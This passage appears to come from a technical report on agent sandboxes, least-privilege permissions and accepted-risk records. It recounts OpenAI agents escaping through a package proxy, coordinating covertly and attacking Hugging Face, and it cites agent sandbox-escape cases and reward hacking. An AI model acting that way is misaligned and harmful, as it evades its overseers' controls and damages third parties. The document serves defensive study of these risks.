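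A benchmark would probably have missed Cowork's original problem, because the agent could do its work whenever the machine started properly. A team that tests a restriction should therefore also test what happens when the sandbox fails.

### Predicting what an agent will need

If software could predict an agent's needs from its task, developers wouldn't have to test each route by hand. Noyan (2026) tested this idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using office tasks at an invented company. Two models read each task description and chose from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

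On 100 test tasks, a small model that Noyan trained for this purpose granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% and withheld a necessary one in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of its grants that are correct) of at least 90%. No setting he tried met both conditions.

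The predictions still removed much more access than job roles did. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure, and adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. But the higher figure includes permissions removed by mistake, so part of the reduction comes from the same errors that made tasks fail. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get the model to grant too many permissions.

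Results for coding agents are similar in kind. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthBench as a test in which coding agents must write the narrowest file permissions that a task allows. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models can withhold access the task needs while granting access it doesn't need. Making such a model stricter overall would reduce the unneeded access but also withhold more of the access the task needs.

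Past runs are another source, but they record what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) shows that agents choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do, and may switch to the more powerful ones after a temporary failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. A policy based on their logs would permanently allow this unneeded access. Logs can also miss a route that the agent needs only once a month.

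Another approach is to predict what users will allow. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) was right 66.9% of the time without a history of the user's choices, and 94.4% of the time on predictions it made with high confidence. Such predictions could save users some decisions, but users often permit more than a task requires, so their choices are weak evidence of what the task needs.

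### Testing a route by removing it

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a task needs each permission. Its system reads a repository's instruction file for coding agents and lists the permissions the file requests. It runs a task with all of them, then repeats it with each one removed in turn, restoring the project between runs. If the work passes the same tests with and without a permission, and removing it really reduced access, the task didn't need that permission.

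Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. Every run used the same model and the same task, renaming a function. A rename clearly doesn't require uploading files to a stranger, but it is much harder to decide what a month of varied work requires.

Shi and colleagues also caution that a failed run doesn't show that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent might have failed anyway. They add that two permissions may each look unnecessary because either can replace the other, but removing both could break the task.

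These studies suggest a test that a small team could run before it accepts a route:

1. Choose tasks that represent the agent's real work, including rare ones. Decide how to check each result without relying on the agent's own report or requiring the route under test.
2. Run the tasks several times with the route open, and record the success rate, time and cost.
3. Close that route only. Confirm from inside the sandbox that it is closed, that no other route gives the same access, and that permitted operations still work.
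4. Run the same tasks again from the same starting point. Record what fails, what costs more and which operations the sandbox refuses.
5. For each new failure, try to complete the task by hand with the route closed. If this works, improve the agent's instructions or tools, or correct a faulty check.
6. If it doesn't work, try a narrower substitute, such as access during set-up only, a single registry or a broker, and run the tasks again.

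If a narrower substitute works, the team should leave the wider route closed. If none works, the team has shown that those tasks need the route, but the owner still has to decide whether they are worth the risk.

The number of tasks limits what a test with no failures can show. If 30 independent, representative tasks all succeed with the route closed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable if someone can reopen the route in a minute, but not if the agent has to repair a payment system overnight.

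For the failing test, a developer could have the agent fix 30 old bugs from the same repository without the push token. The agent would leave each fix in a local copy, and the developer would fetch it and run the tests. Removing access to the package registry would probably cause some failures, because a few of the old fixes likely needed a new library version. The developer could then try opening one registry during set-up, and would have to accept a wider route only for the fixes that still failed.

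## Whether an accepted risk stays the size it was

Testing a route in this way shows whether an agent needs it now. A team can accept the risk for good reasons and still be wrong a few months later, because the risk depends on things that change, such as the agent's abilities and what the allowed service connects to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after getting online through a route that OpenAI had left open for a sensible reason.

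### Why OpenAI allowed the package proxy

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. So that they could install software, OpenAI let them contact a package proxy, an internal service that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. The proxy was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

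OpenAI explains in its technical report that the proxy let agents install packages with less direct contact with outside servers and was also more reliable. The obvious alternative, letting every sandbox contact the public registries itself, would have allowed broader access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had also tested the sandbox before relying on it.

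Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He may be right about ExploitGym, since its tasks are fixed and OpenAI could probably have installed the packages before each run. But OpenAI used the same sandbox service for many kinds of training and evaluation, some of which did require packages. When many projects share a service, it is easy to give one of them access that only the others need.

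### The assumption that failed

The proxy needed internet access to get packages. OpenAI assumed that agents with no internet connection of their own could use the proxy only for that. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used it to reach other sites.

The agents also used the proxy to communicate, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents' permissions for installing packages also let them leave messages, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had overlooked this function of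 an allowed service, much as Anthropic had overlooked the Files API.

Communication between agents can make a risk much larger than an estimate for a single session suggests. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, the average number of escapes is one. If the first to succeed can tell the others, and they all follow, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out, so the average is about 632. In OpenAI's case, METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message board during the attack and had joined it at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

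OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while agents were already misusing the proxy. Some training tasks rewarded agents that succeeded by unintended means, and agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. The open route may therefore have helped make agents better at exploiting it. Most developers don't train their own models, so this danger mainly concerns AI companies.

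### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to reconsider. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

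The proxy failed under the agents' activity on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the weak points they had found. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents were online again, and they later got past the network controls through a separate flaw in the proxy. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

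The repair fixed the flaw that responders knew about, but the agents still had access to an online service they had just taken over. OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A note left on a package server could easily have looked like a curiosity in May. But by July the responders had evidence that the agents could defeat the proxy's controls, so they should have reconsidered the decision to allow the proxy as well as fixing the bug.

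OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after they first got online through the proxy. It has since made these changes:

| What OpenAI had relied on | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox with no direct connection is offline | Agents got online through the proxy | High-risk work may not have an indirect route either, apart from a cached service for specific tasks |
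| The proxy only supplies packages | Agents used it to exchange messages and files | OpenAI removed the proxy from this research environment |
| The sandbox will hold without anyone monitoring the agents' reasoning | The attack went on for days before OpenAI recognised it | Monitoring is compulsory when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation |
| Staff will recognise a serious problem | On-call staff let the June run continue | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

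OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that stricter controls would slow its research, and some of that research was still waiting for security upgrades in late August. OpenAI could evidently work without the proxy, though more slowly, and the delay seemed worthwhile once the company knew what the proxy could lead to.

METR did not assess the safeguards or the repairs, so this account of them relies on what OpenAI has said. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company used what it learned from this attack to improve its monitors, so they may work less well against an unfamiliar one.

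### What an allowed service brings with it

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent that can take over an allowlisted service can reach whatever that service can reach. Teams usually judge each allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. An evaluation sandbox presumably holds little worth stealing, so the package proxy would have looked almost harmless by that measure. Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decision, suffered the main loss.

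The risk of an allowed service therefore also depends on what the service can reach, what flaws it has and whether the agent can find them. A team can learn what the service can reach from its configuration. Flaws are harder to judge, because a service with none on record may not have faced a capable attacker. After the incident, Willison noted that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

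GitLab recommends blocking proxy functions that builds never use, limiting the sites the proxy can contact, watching it for unusual traffic, and treating any service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. GitLab wrote this before OpenAI published its technical report, and it blamed the July escape partly on a flaw that OpenAI dates to June. OpenAI had already blocked that flaw when the agents found another way out, so blocking individual functions was not enough.

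Limiting the proxy's own connections looks more useful, because it works even if nobody knows which flaw an agent will find. A proxy that could contact only package registries would have been much less useful to the agents. They could still have done harm, since some registries accept uploads, and the agents did store material in a stranger's account on such a service. Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did in June.

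The same reasoning applies to protective services, such as a broker that holds a GitHub credential, because the agent can contact them too. In the forty-repository example, an agent that took over the broker could change all 40 repositories if the broker held the app's private key, but only one if the broker held a token for that repository. A team that moves a credential outside the sandbox should still limit what the credential can access.

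### How far the case applies to ordinary agents

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and the conditions were unusual. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and let some agents work far longer than customers' agents can. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the full chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

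A single agent fixing a failing test is very unlikely to find a way through a package proxy on its own. But a flaw that was very expensive to find may cost almost nothing to reuse. OpenAI's agents passed their methods to each other, and a human attacker could put a known method into an injected instruction. The number of sessions also matters. If a hundredfold reduction cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure from one session in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company that ran a million sessions a year would still have about ten attacks.

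JFrog concludes that vendors must fix flaws quickly, and reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But the agents had been getting online since May, and even a quick vendor can't patch a flaw until someone notices it. JFrog's other conclusion, that developers should assume an agent will find and use any resource it can access, is more useful here.

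The developer in the failing-test example can still use a company's package proxy, since direct access to the public registries would expose the sandbox to more outside servers. Allowing access only during set-up would be safest. If the agent needs packages later, the company can restrict the proxy to the registries its projects use and keep the proxy software up to date.

### Files that other programs trust

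An agent can also affect the host without leaving the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven cases that the security firm Pillar found in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

This is possible because editors and their extensions look in the project folder for settings and helper programs, and sometimes run what they find without asking the user. The agent was allowed to write the file and the editor was allowed to run it, so neither broke its rules. A push that starts an automated job works much the same way. One of Pillar's cases was closer to OpenAI's, because the agent could contact a background service on the developer's computer that had far more access than the agent.

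The vendors fixed five of the seven problems, and OpenAI also paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw in Codex. No vendor refused outright to treat a finding as a flaw. Google came closest when it accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid vulnerabilities but then downgraded both because it considered them hard to exploit. For one, it said the attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions.

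That condition may be easy to meet, since developers often open unfamiliar repositories. A judgement about difficulty can also go out of date. An attack that takes a skilled person a week may take a later model an hour, so a vendor that lowers a rating because an attack is difficult should review that rating when models improve.

Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its cases also don't show how often attackers use such methods. But the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the problems were real.

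The size of the risk from an agent's write access to the workspace depends on which other programs read the files. If a developer accepts that risk in January and installs a new editor extension in March, the risk may grow even though the agent and the sandbox haven't changed. The developer should therefore note in the accepted-risk list that other programs may run what the agent writes, and should check new extensions with that in mind.

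### How claude-sandbox changed its scope

A team can also reopen a decision before anything goes badly wrong. claude-sandbox's developers did so in June 2026, when they made the tool block internal networks by default, less than six weeks after settling its scope.

The sandbox already hid most credentials, which limited what an attacker could read but not which machines they could reach. An assessment that considered only stolen data would have missed the danger to the laboratories' motion controllers.

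Other tools couldn't fill the gap either. For network filtering, claude-sandbox's developers had relied on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which filters connections by hostname. Their users contact laboratory devices by numeric address, so the built-in sandbox couldn't express the rule they needed. A team that puts a risk out of scope because another tool is supposed to cover it should first check that the tool does.

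The new default applies only to Claude, so other programs in the developer's container keep their normal network access. The developers closed only the route with the worst consequences, so Claude can still contact the public internet and any device that the user lists. If the host lacks the software to enforce the block, Claude does not start. A user can turn the block off, which restores the old exposure.

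### What should reopen an acceptance

These cases suggest six events after which a team should look again at an accepted risk:

| Event | Why the earlier decision may no longer hold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may find flaws that the old model missed, or keep trying where the old one gave up | Whether the sandbox still stops it when its task is impossible |
| A new function in an allowed service | The same allowlist entry now permits more | Whether the agent can use the function, and with whose account |
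| A wider token | The agent can change or read more than before | The blast radius if an attacker takes over one session |
| An incident or near miss | An assumption behind the decision may be false | Whether the repair deals with that assumption or only with one flaw |
| A new kind of user | The stakes may be higher, or the user less able to oversee the agent | What the new users' machines and networks can reach |
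| A new program that reads the agent's files | It may run something that the agent wrote | Whether it asks before running anything from the project |

In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, similarly advises teams to repeat the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. That qualifier matters because vendors release models so often that a small team couldn't review every route each time. A team could follow the example of OpenAI's new monitoring rule, which applies from a stated level of capability upwards, by doing a short check for each new model and a full review when a model is clearly better at attacking software.

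When someone on the team issues a wider token, that person can start the review, but some of the other events are easy to miss. A service provider can add a function without telling the teams that allowlist the service, and the allowlist entry will look the same as before. Because a team may not notice such a change, it should also review the route at fixed intervals.

After an incident, the route should stay closed until the risk owner has decided whether to accept its risk again. The engineers who repair a service can confirm they fixed a particular flaw, but they may not know about earlier warnings or have the authority to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI is now clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

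A review can also lead a team to allow more access, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude access that it would once have rejected. In the failing-test example, a developer who had withheld the push token might reasonably issue it after the company protects its main branch and stops pushes from starting jobs with access to secrets. If the company later decides to let outsiders start the agent, the developer should reconsider the token before they can do so.

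## How an accepted-risk list is recorded, tested and audited

A team can properly reopen a decision only if someone recorded which risks the team accepted and why. The record also matters to people who had no part in the decision, such as the code's owner or a customer. A customer can't tell from a developer's published list whether the owner of a particular repository accepted the listed risks.

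### How FedRAMP treats a weakness that the system needs

The US government has a similar problem with cloud services, and its FedRAMP programme assesses the security of those that federal agencies want to use. The provider lists the known weaknesses in a plan of action, which an official at the agency reads before approving the service. According to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, the official may require the provider to fix or reduce some risks first, depending on how much risk the agency tolerates. The official fits NIST's idea of a risk owner because the agency would bear the loss.

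Some weaknesses can't be fixed because the system needs them to work as intended, or because a vendor refuses to supply a fix. FedRAMP calls these "operational requirements", and they closely resemble the open routes that an agent can't work without. An independent assessor must validate each one, or the agency's official must approve it. FedRAMP won't approve one for a weakness rated High. An approved operational requirement still counts as an open risk, and the provider must reassess it periodically.

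A provider can avoid the High rating by reducing the risk. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* explains that a provider can first apply to lower the rating, and that the reviewers then consider the adjusted rating. The provider has to describe the protections that make an attack less likely or less damaging. A company that followed this rule for its agents could reject a token that covers 40 repositories, even though the agent has to push code, and then accept a token that covers one repository.

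Plans of action also record who is responsible for what. Knox Systems' *POA&M in FedRAMP* lists the weakness and its severity, the affected part of the system, the planned steps and their owners, the completion date, and the approval status of any exception. ComplianceForge's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* (2020) adds columns for the reason for an exception and the supporting documents. Its sample entry is an open firewall port, which is very similar to an open route.

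FedRAMP marked its page as legacy material in June 2026, while it moves to new rules. The compliance company Ignyte quotes newer guidance under which agencies should write plans only for actions they need to take or accept themselves, and should not ask providers to convert their "accepted vulnerability records" into those plans. A similar division would suit agent sandboxes, with the developer recording the exposures and the repository's owner recording the decision to accept them.

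### Which parts fit an agent sandbox

FedRAMP lets an assessor combine several unauthorised external services into one risk, but the provider must still list each service separately because the remedies and protections will probably differ. An accepted-risk list should treat an allowlist the same way. If one entry covers "common development sites", the owner can't tell that some of them accept uploads from anyone with an account.

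It also helps to separate routes the agent needs from flaws awaiting a vendor's fix. FedRAMP requires a provider to ask the vendor about such a fix at least once a month. For a user of agent_sandbox, the selective network forwarding that its developers have "not yet implemented" is such a fix, so the user should ask about it regularly instead of treating the open network as permanent.

The deadlines fit less well because they are for repairs. FedRAMP gives providers 30 days to fix a high risk, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one, but a team that means to keep a route needs a date on which its decision expires. The severity ratings are also hard to transfer, because they often come from scanners, and a scanner wouldn't flag a push token that works as intended. ComplianceForge's form has no column for the function a route serves or the narrower routes the team tried, so an outsider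 can't judge whether the route was necessary.

FedRAMP also relies on an assessor and an official from outside the provider. A three-person team has neither, but it can at least have someone other than the sandbox's maintainer approve each entry.

### Two entries for the failing test

In this invented example, a company has an agent fix failing tests in a private repository overnight. Nobody is there to fetch the results, so the agent pushes them itself. The company's entries for the model API and the push might look like this.

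| Field | Calling the model | Returning the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Send text to the model and receive its replies | Hand over the fix when nobody is there to fetch it |
| Route | A broker outside the sandbox holds the key and forwards calls to the provider's API | A broker outside the sandbox pushes the fix to a new branch and opens a draft pull request |
| Alternatives rejected | A key inside the sandbox, because any program there could read it; an in-house model, because it fixed too few tests in a trial | Fetching by a developer, because nobody is on duty; a push token inside the sandbox, because it would work on every unprotected branch |
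| Limits | Model messages only; the broker discards any other key; no direct connection to the provider; no passwords or customer data in the project folder | One repository; at most 100 files; no changes to workflow files or dependency lists; no automated jobs before a review |
| What remains | The provider receives any code the agent reads | A reviewer may miss a malicious change |
| Owner | The head of engineering, who answers for the code | The head of engineering |
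| Evidence | Dated tests in which a second account's key, a file upload and a direct connection all failed; a scan of the folder for passwords and customer data | Thirty old bugs, showing which fixes work under these limits; dated tests in which a push to the main branch, a push to a second repository, an oversized change, edits to protected files and an early automated job all failed |
| Monitoring | The broker logs the function and size of each call and alerts the security engineer to unusual volumes | The security engineer compares the broker's log with GitHub's record of pushes every week |
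| Expiry | 90 days after approval | 90 days after approval |
| Triggers for an earlier review | The provider adds a function or changes how long it keeps data; a much more capable model; an incident | Outsiders can start the agent; a push can start a new job; the main branch loses its protection; an incident |

Each limit needs a test, because otherwise the reader has to trust the developer that it holds. The row of rejected alternatives lets the reader dispute the decision. For example, if the company already has an engineer on duty at night, that engineer could fetch the fix, and the push would no longer be justified.

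The ban on customer data exists because the head of engineering can't accept a risk on behalf of the company's customers. If the tests need real customer records, the company has to change the tests or get agreement from someone with authority over that data.

The ninety-day expiry period is a judgement. Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*, agency officials review a provider's plan every month, which would probably be too much for a small team with many routes. The exact period matters less than making sure the route closes on the expiry date unless the owner renews it. If it stays open by default, the owner is again accepting the risk passively.

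### Testing whether the sandbox enforces its rules

A configuration test checks that the sandbox does what its developer claims. GitLab's sandbox for agents that run in automated jobs is a good example because its rules are specific. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the agent can contact four destinations by default: its own machine, the computer that hosts its container, the customer's GitLab site, and the GitLab service that directs the agent's work. Nobody can remove them. The agent can write only to its working folder and a temporary folder, and it can't read SSH keys.

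GitLab recommends testing these rules with an agent job that "prints its own evidence". Such a job could try to contact one permitted address and one forbidden address, read an SSH key, and write outside its folder, then print each result in the log. An outsider could run the same job and compare the results instead of relying on the developer's description.

The test matters because the sandbox may not be running. If the sandbox software is missing, or the job lacks the privileges to start it, GitLab by default runs the agent anyway and prints a warning. The network rules then don't apply, and the agent can contact anything that the job's machine can. The agent may still fix the failing test, so a developer who looks only at the fix wouldn't notice that the sandbox was off.

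Since version 19.6, administrators can make the job fail instead. But GitLab enforces this by looking for a command with the right name. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls what that command does, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for such projects. The set-up script also runs before the sandbox starts, and GitLab warns that it can read the access tokens of the user who started the job. GitLab therefore advises projects to have a security reviewer approve any changes to the file that contains the script.

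That file also holds the project's allowed domains. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* notes that branch protection and approval rules cover it, so a reviewer can look up who added a domain and who approved it. This audit trail takes little extra work, but it is incomplete because administrators can also allow domains through GitLab's settings pages, and those changes don't appear in the file's history.

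A configuration test can also give a misleading result. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compare five sandbox products and never count an inconclusive result as a pass or a fail. If a GitLab job's container has no download tool, for example, a failed download doesn't show whether the network rules work. One product they examined, arrakis, had no system-call filter on its main thread but had one on its other 32 threads, so a test of the main thread alone would have wrongly reported that the protection was missing.

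Teams often accept the risk of kernel flaws on condition that they install fixes promptly. In their data, the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when a coordinated disclosure was published, but some products took more than 471 days to adopt the newer version. An auditor can check this condition by comparing the date of the fix with the version the sandbox runs.

### Looking for functions the list missed

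A sandbox can pass its configuration test and still leak data, as Cowork's did when its proxy correctly allowed an upload to Anthropic's API. GitLab's four permanent destinations may pose a similar risk. A configuration test would confirm that the agent can contact gitlab.com, but customers share that site with strangers. The host computer's address is also worth examining because its risk depends on which services are running there.

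GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* gives a risk profile for each way of running its agents. It concludes that the sandboxed one breaks the lethal trifecta by combining the sandbox with narrow permissions and limits on tools. It warns that without strict limits on tools, the others have the whole trifecta and rely mainly on human approval for security. These claims are useful because an outsider can try to disprove them. The first presumably fails whenever a job falls back to running without the sandbox.

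An adversarial tester looks for unintended uses of the permitted routes. To test the company's API entry, the tester could open a second account with the provider and try every documented function with that account's key. To test the push, they could try to post text in another repository, which is how Claude got past Airut's limits in one of its nightly attacks. The tester should use a harmless marked file and company-owned accounts so that a successful attack doesn't leak real data.

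When a test attack on the sandbox succeeds, the company can add the route to its accepted-risk list or close it. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the tester's skill and persistence. An auditor could learn almost nothing from a test date alone, so the company should also record who or what attacked the sandbox, which model they used, how many attempts they made and how long they had.

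### What the logs can show

Anthropic warns that a log may contain no sign of an attack that worked. If hidden text in a tool's output steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. In the company's API entry, for example, an injected instruction could make the agent include a password in an ordinary message to the model. The monitoring in that entry can catch a sudden flood of data, but it wouldn't catch this call, which would have the right key, the right function and a normal size.

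How much a log reveals also depends on what the proxy reads. In the Cowork attack, a log of hostnames would have shown only another call to api.anthropic.com, but from a log that identified the function and the account, a reviewer could have recognised that a file was going to a stranger. A broker can record those details, so a team that installs one to limit API calls also gets a much better log.

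Anthropic inspects tool output before the model reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Checking first makes sense for exfiltration, since finding a leaked password in the log the next morning doesn't undo the leak. Logs are still useful for other purposes, such as checking whether anyone used a route. If the overnight agent hasn't pushed anything for three months, the company has a good reason not to renew the entry.

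A virtual machine makes logging harder because it can keep out a company's own monitoring software, as Cowork's did. Anthropic offers event logs instead, but an auditor who uses them depends on which events Anthropic chose to export. A company could run a monitor inside the machine, but Ghosh (2026) argues in *Tracekit Box* that hostile code with administrator rights could kill the monitor or feed it false information.

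### Signed records from outside the sandbox

Ghosh's system, Tracekit Box, records what crosses the boundary instead. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, so anything it sends must pass through one of a few channels on the host. A separate program called a signer must approve each command before it starts, each connection before it opens, and each changed file before it reaches the developer's copy of the project. The signer digitally signs each record and links it to the previous one, so anyone can detect a later change. The operator can export the whole run as a file that others can verify offline. If the signer stops responding, new commands and connections fail, which is the opposite of GitLab's default.

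For the failing test, the record would cover the command that started the agent, each connection to the package registry, the path and size of each model call, and the decision on every changed file. An auditor could compare the record with the company's list and see whether the agent used any route that isn't on it. The record wouldn't cover what the agent did inside the machine. If the agent ran a script with a hundred commands, the record would contain only the original command and whatever crossed the boundary.

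A valid signature shows that nobody changed the record after signing, but the record could have been wrong from the start. Ghosh tested the system with malformed input and found a flaw in the proxy that could have sent a real credential to another site while the record named only the permitted one. Ghosh fixed this and eight other flaws found the same way.

In every run that Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system. The agent couldn't reach the signing key, but another program belonging to that user could have used it to forge records. Ghosh also acknowledges that the records don't show whose machine produced them. To satisfy an outside auditor, the company would need to run the signer under a separate account and have a second machine confirm the records as they accumulate.

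Tracekit Box doesn't check what is sent to a permitted host. Its credential protection covers the user's own key, but the attacker in the Cowork case supplied a different one. The same upload would probably succeed in Tracekit Box, although the path in the record might reveal it.

Ghosh, who built the system, reports that it passed 13 scripted checks, such as whether it refused a connection to an address that wasn't on the list. Each check covers one representative case, and no one has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to get out. It looks promising for recording which routes an agent used, but there is much less evidence about how well it would withstand an attack.

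### Scoring a sandbox by its layers

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, tries to make sandboxes comparable. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes how it works. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers:

1. Isolation of the running code from the host
2. Limits on processor time, memory and disk space
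3. Access to files
4. Access to the network
5. Protection of credentials
6. Control over harmful actions
7. Logging and audit

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means the agent can ignore the rule. At 2, the agent can't bypass the rule from inside, but an operator could change it. At 3, the kernel enforces the rule and nobody can reverse it while the program runs. At 4, the protected thing is outside the sandbox, such as a credential held by an external broker.

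The taxonomy treats data exfiltration as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. This is easy to check, but Cowork's original design would probably have passed, and it still leaked the user's files. The scores measure how firmly a sandbox enforces a rule, not whether the rule permits too much, so they can't replace an adversarial test.

The taxonomy also suggests combining products and taking the highest score for each layer. This assumes the products don't interfere with each other. A custom proxy in Claude Code can switch off the built-in domain filter, so the combination could be weaker than its scores indicate.

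The project has scored 26 products, but it inferred nearly all the scores from documentation. It supplies a probe for checking the claims against a real sandbox, and verified scores would be much more useful. Andronchik and Lokhmakov test products directly and don't combine the results into one ranking, because operators care about different properties. They also state that their comparison excludes some threats, including attacks between customers who share a system, so readers can tell when it doesn't apply.

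A TechRadar article tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but the public disclosures it used lacked most of the necessary information. The disclosures described the environment as "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and didn't cover the limits on files. The article gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. It also placed the package proxy inside the sandbox, although OpenAI ran it as a separate service. The exercise was still useful because it turned a vague complaint about secrecy into a list of specific questions for OpenAI.

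He also identifies two gaps in the taxonomy. It doesn't score what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly someone can replace stolen credentials. It also scores the quality of logs but not how quickly a warning reaches a person, so the company's entries name the security engineer who receives the alert. They should probably also state how quickly that engineer must respond.

### Safety cases and outside audits

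OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should cover containment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike an accepted-risk list, it has to cover how the protections work together. The company's two entries could each supply part of the evidence, but a safety case would also have to address combinations, such as an agent that reads a password in one session and hides it in a later fix.

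Before the Hugging Face attack, a safety case for OpenAI's evaluation sandbox would have depended on an assumption about the package proxy that turned out to be false. If OpenAI had written this assumption down, a reviewer could have asked for evidence, and an adversarial test of the proxy might have exposed the error. But people often don't notice their assumptions. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, so it might have cited those tests in the safety case and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

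A safety case is worth more if someone outside the company can challenge it. METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards and repairs, so it wasn't an audit of the risks OpenAI had accepted. An auditor would need to see the entries, rerun the tests on the real sandbox, compare the logs with the routes on the list, and look for open routes that aren't on it.

Publishing the full records of accepted risks could help attackers, but an auditor can examine them privately. FedRAMP already has providers keep their monitoring documents in a secure repository for agency officials to review. A laboratory could give an auditor the full entries on similar terms and publish a shorter version that names the remaining risks, the auditor and the date of the last test.
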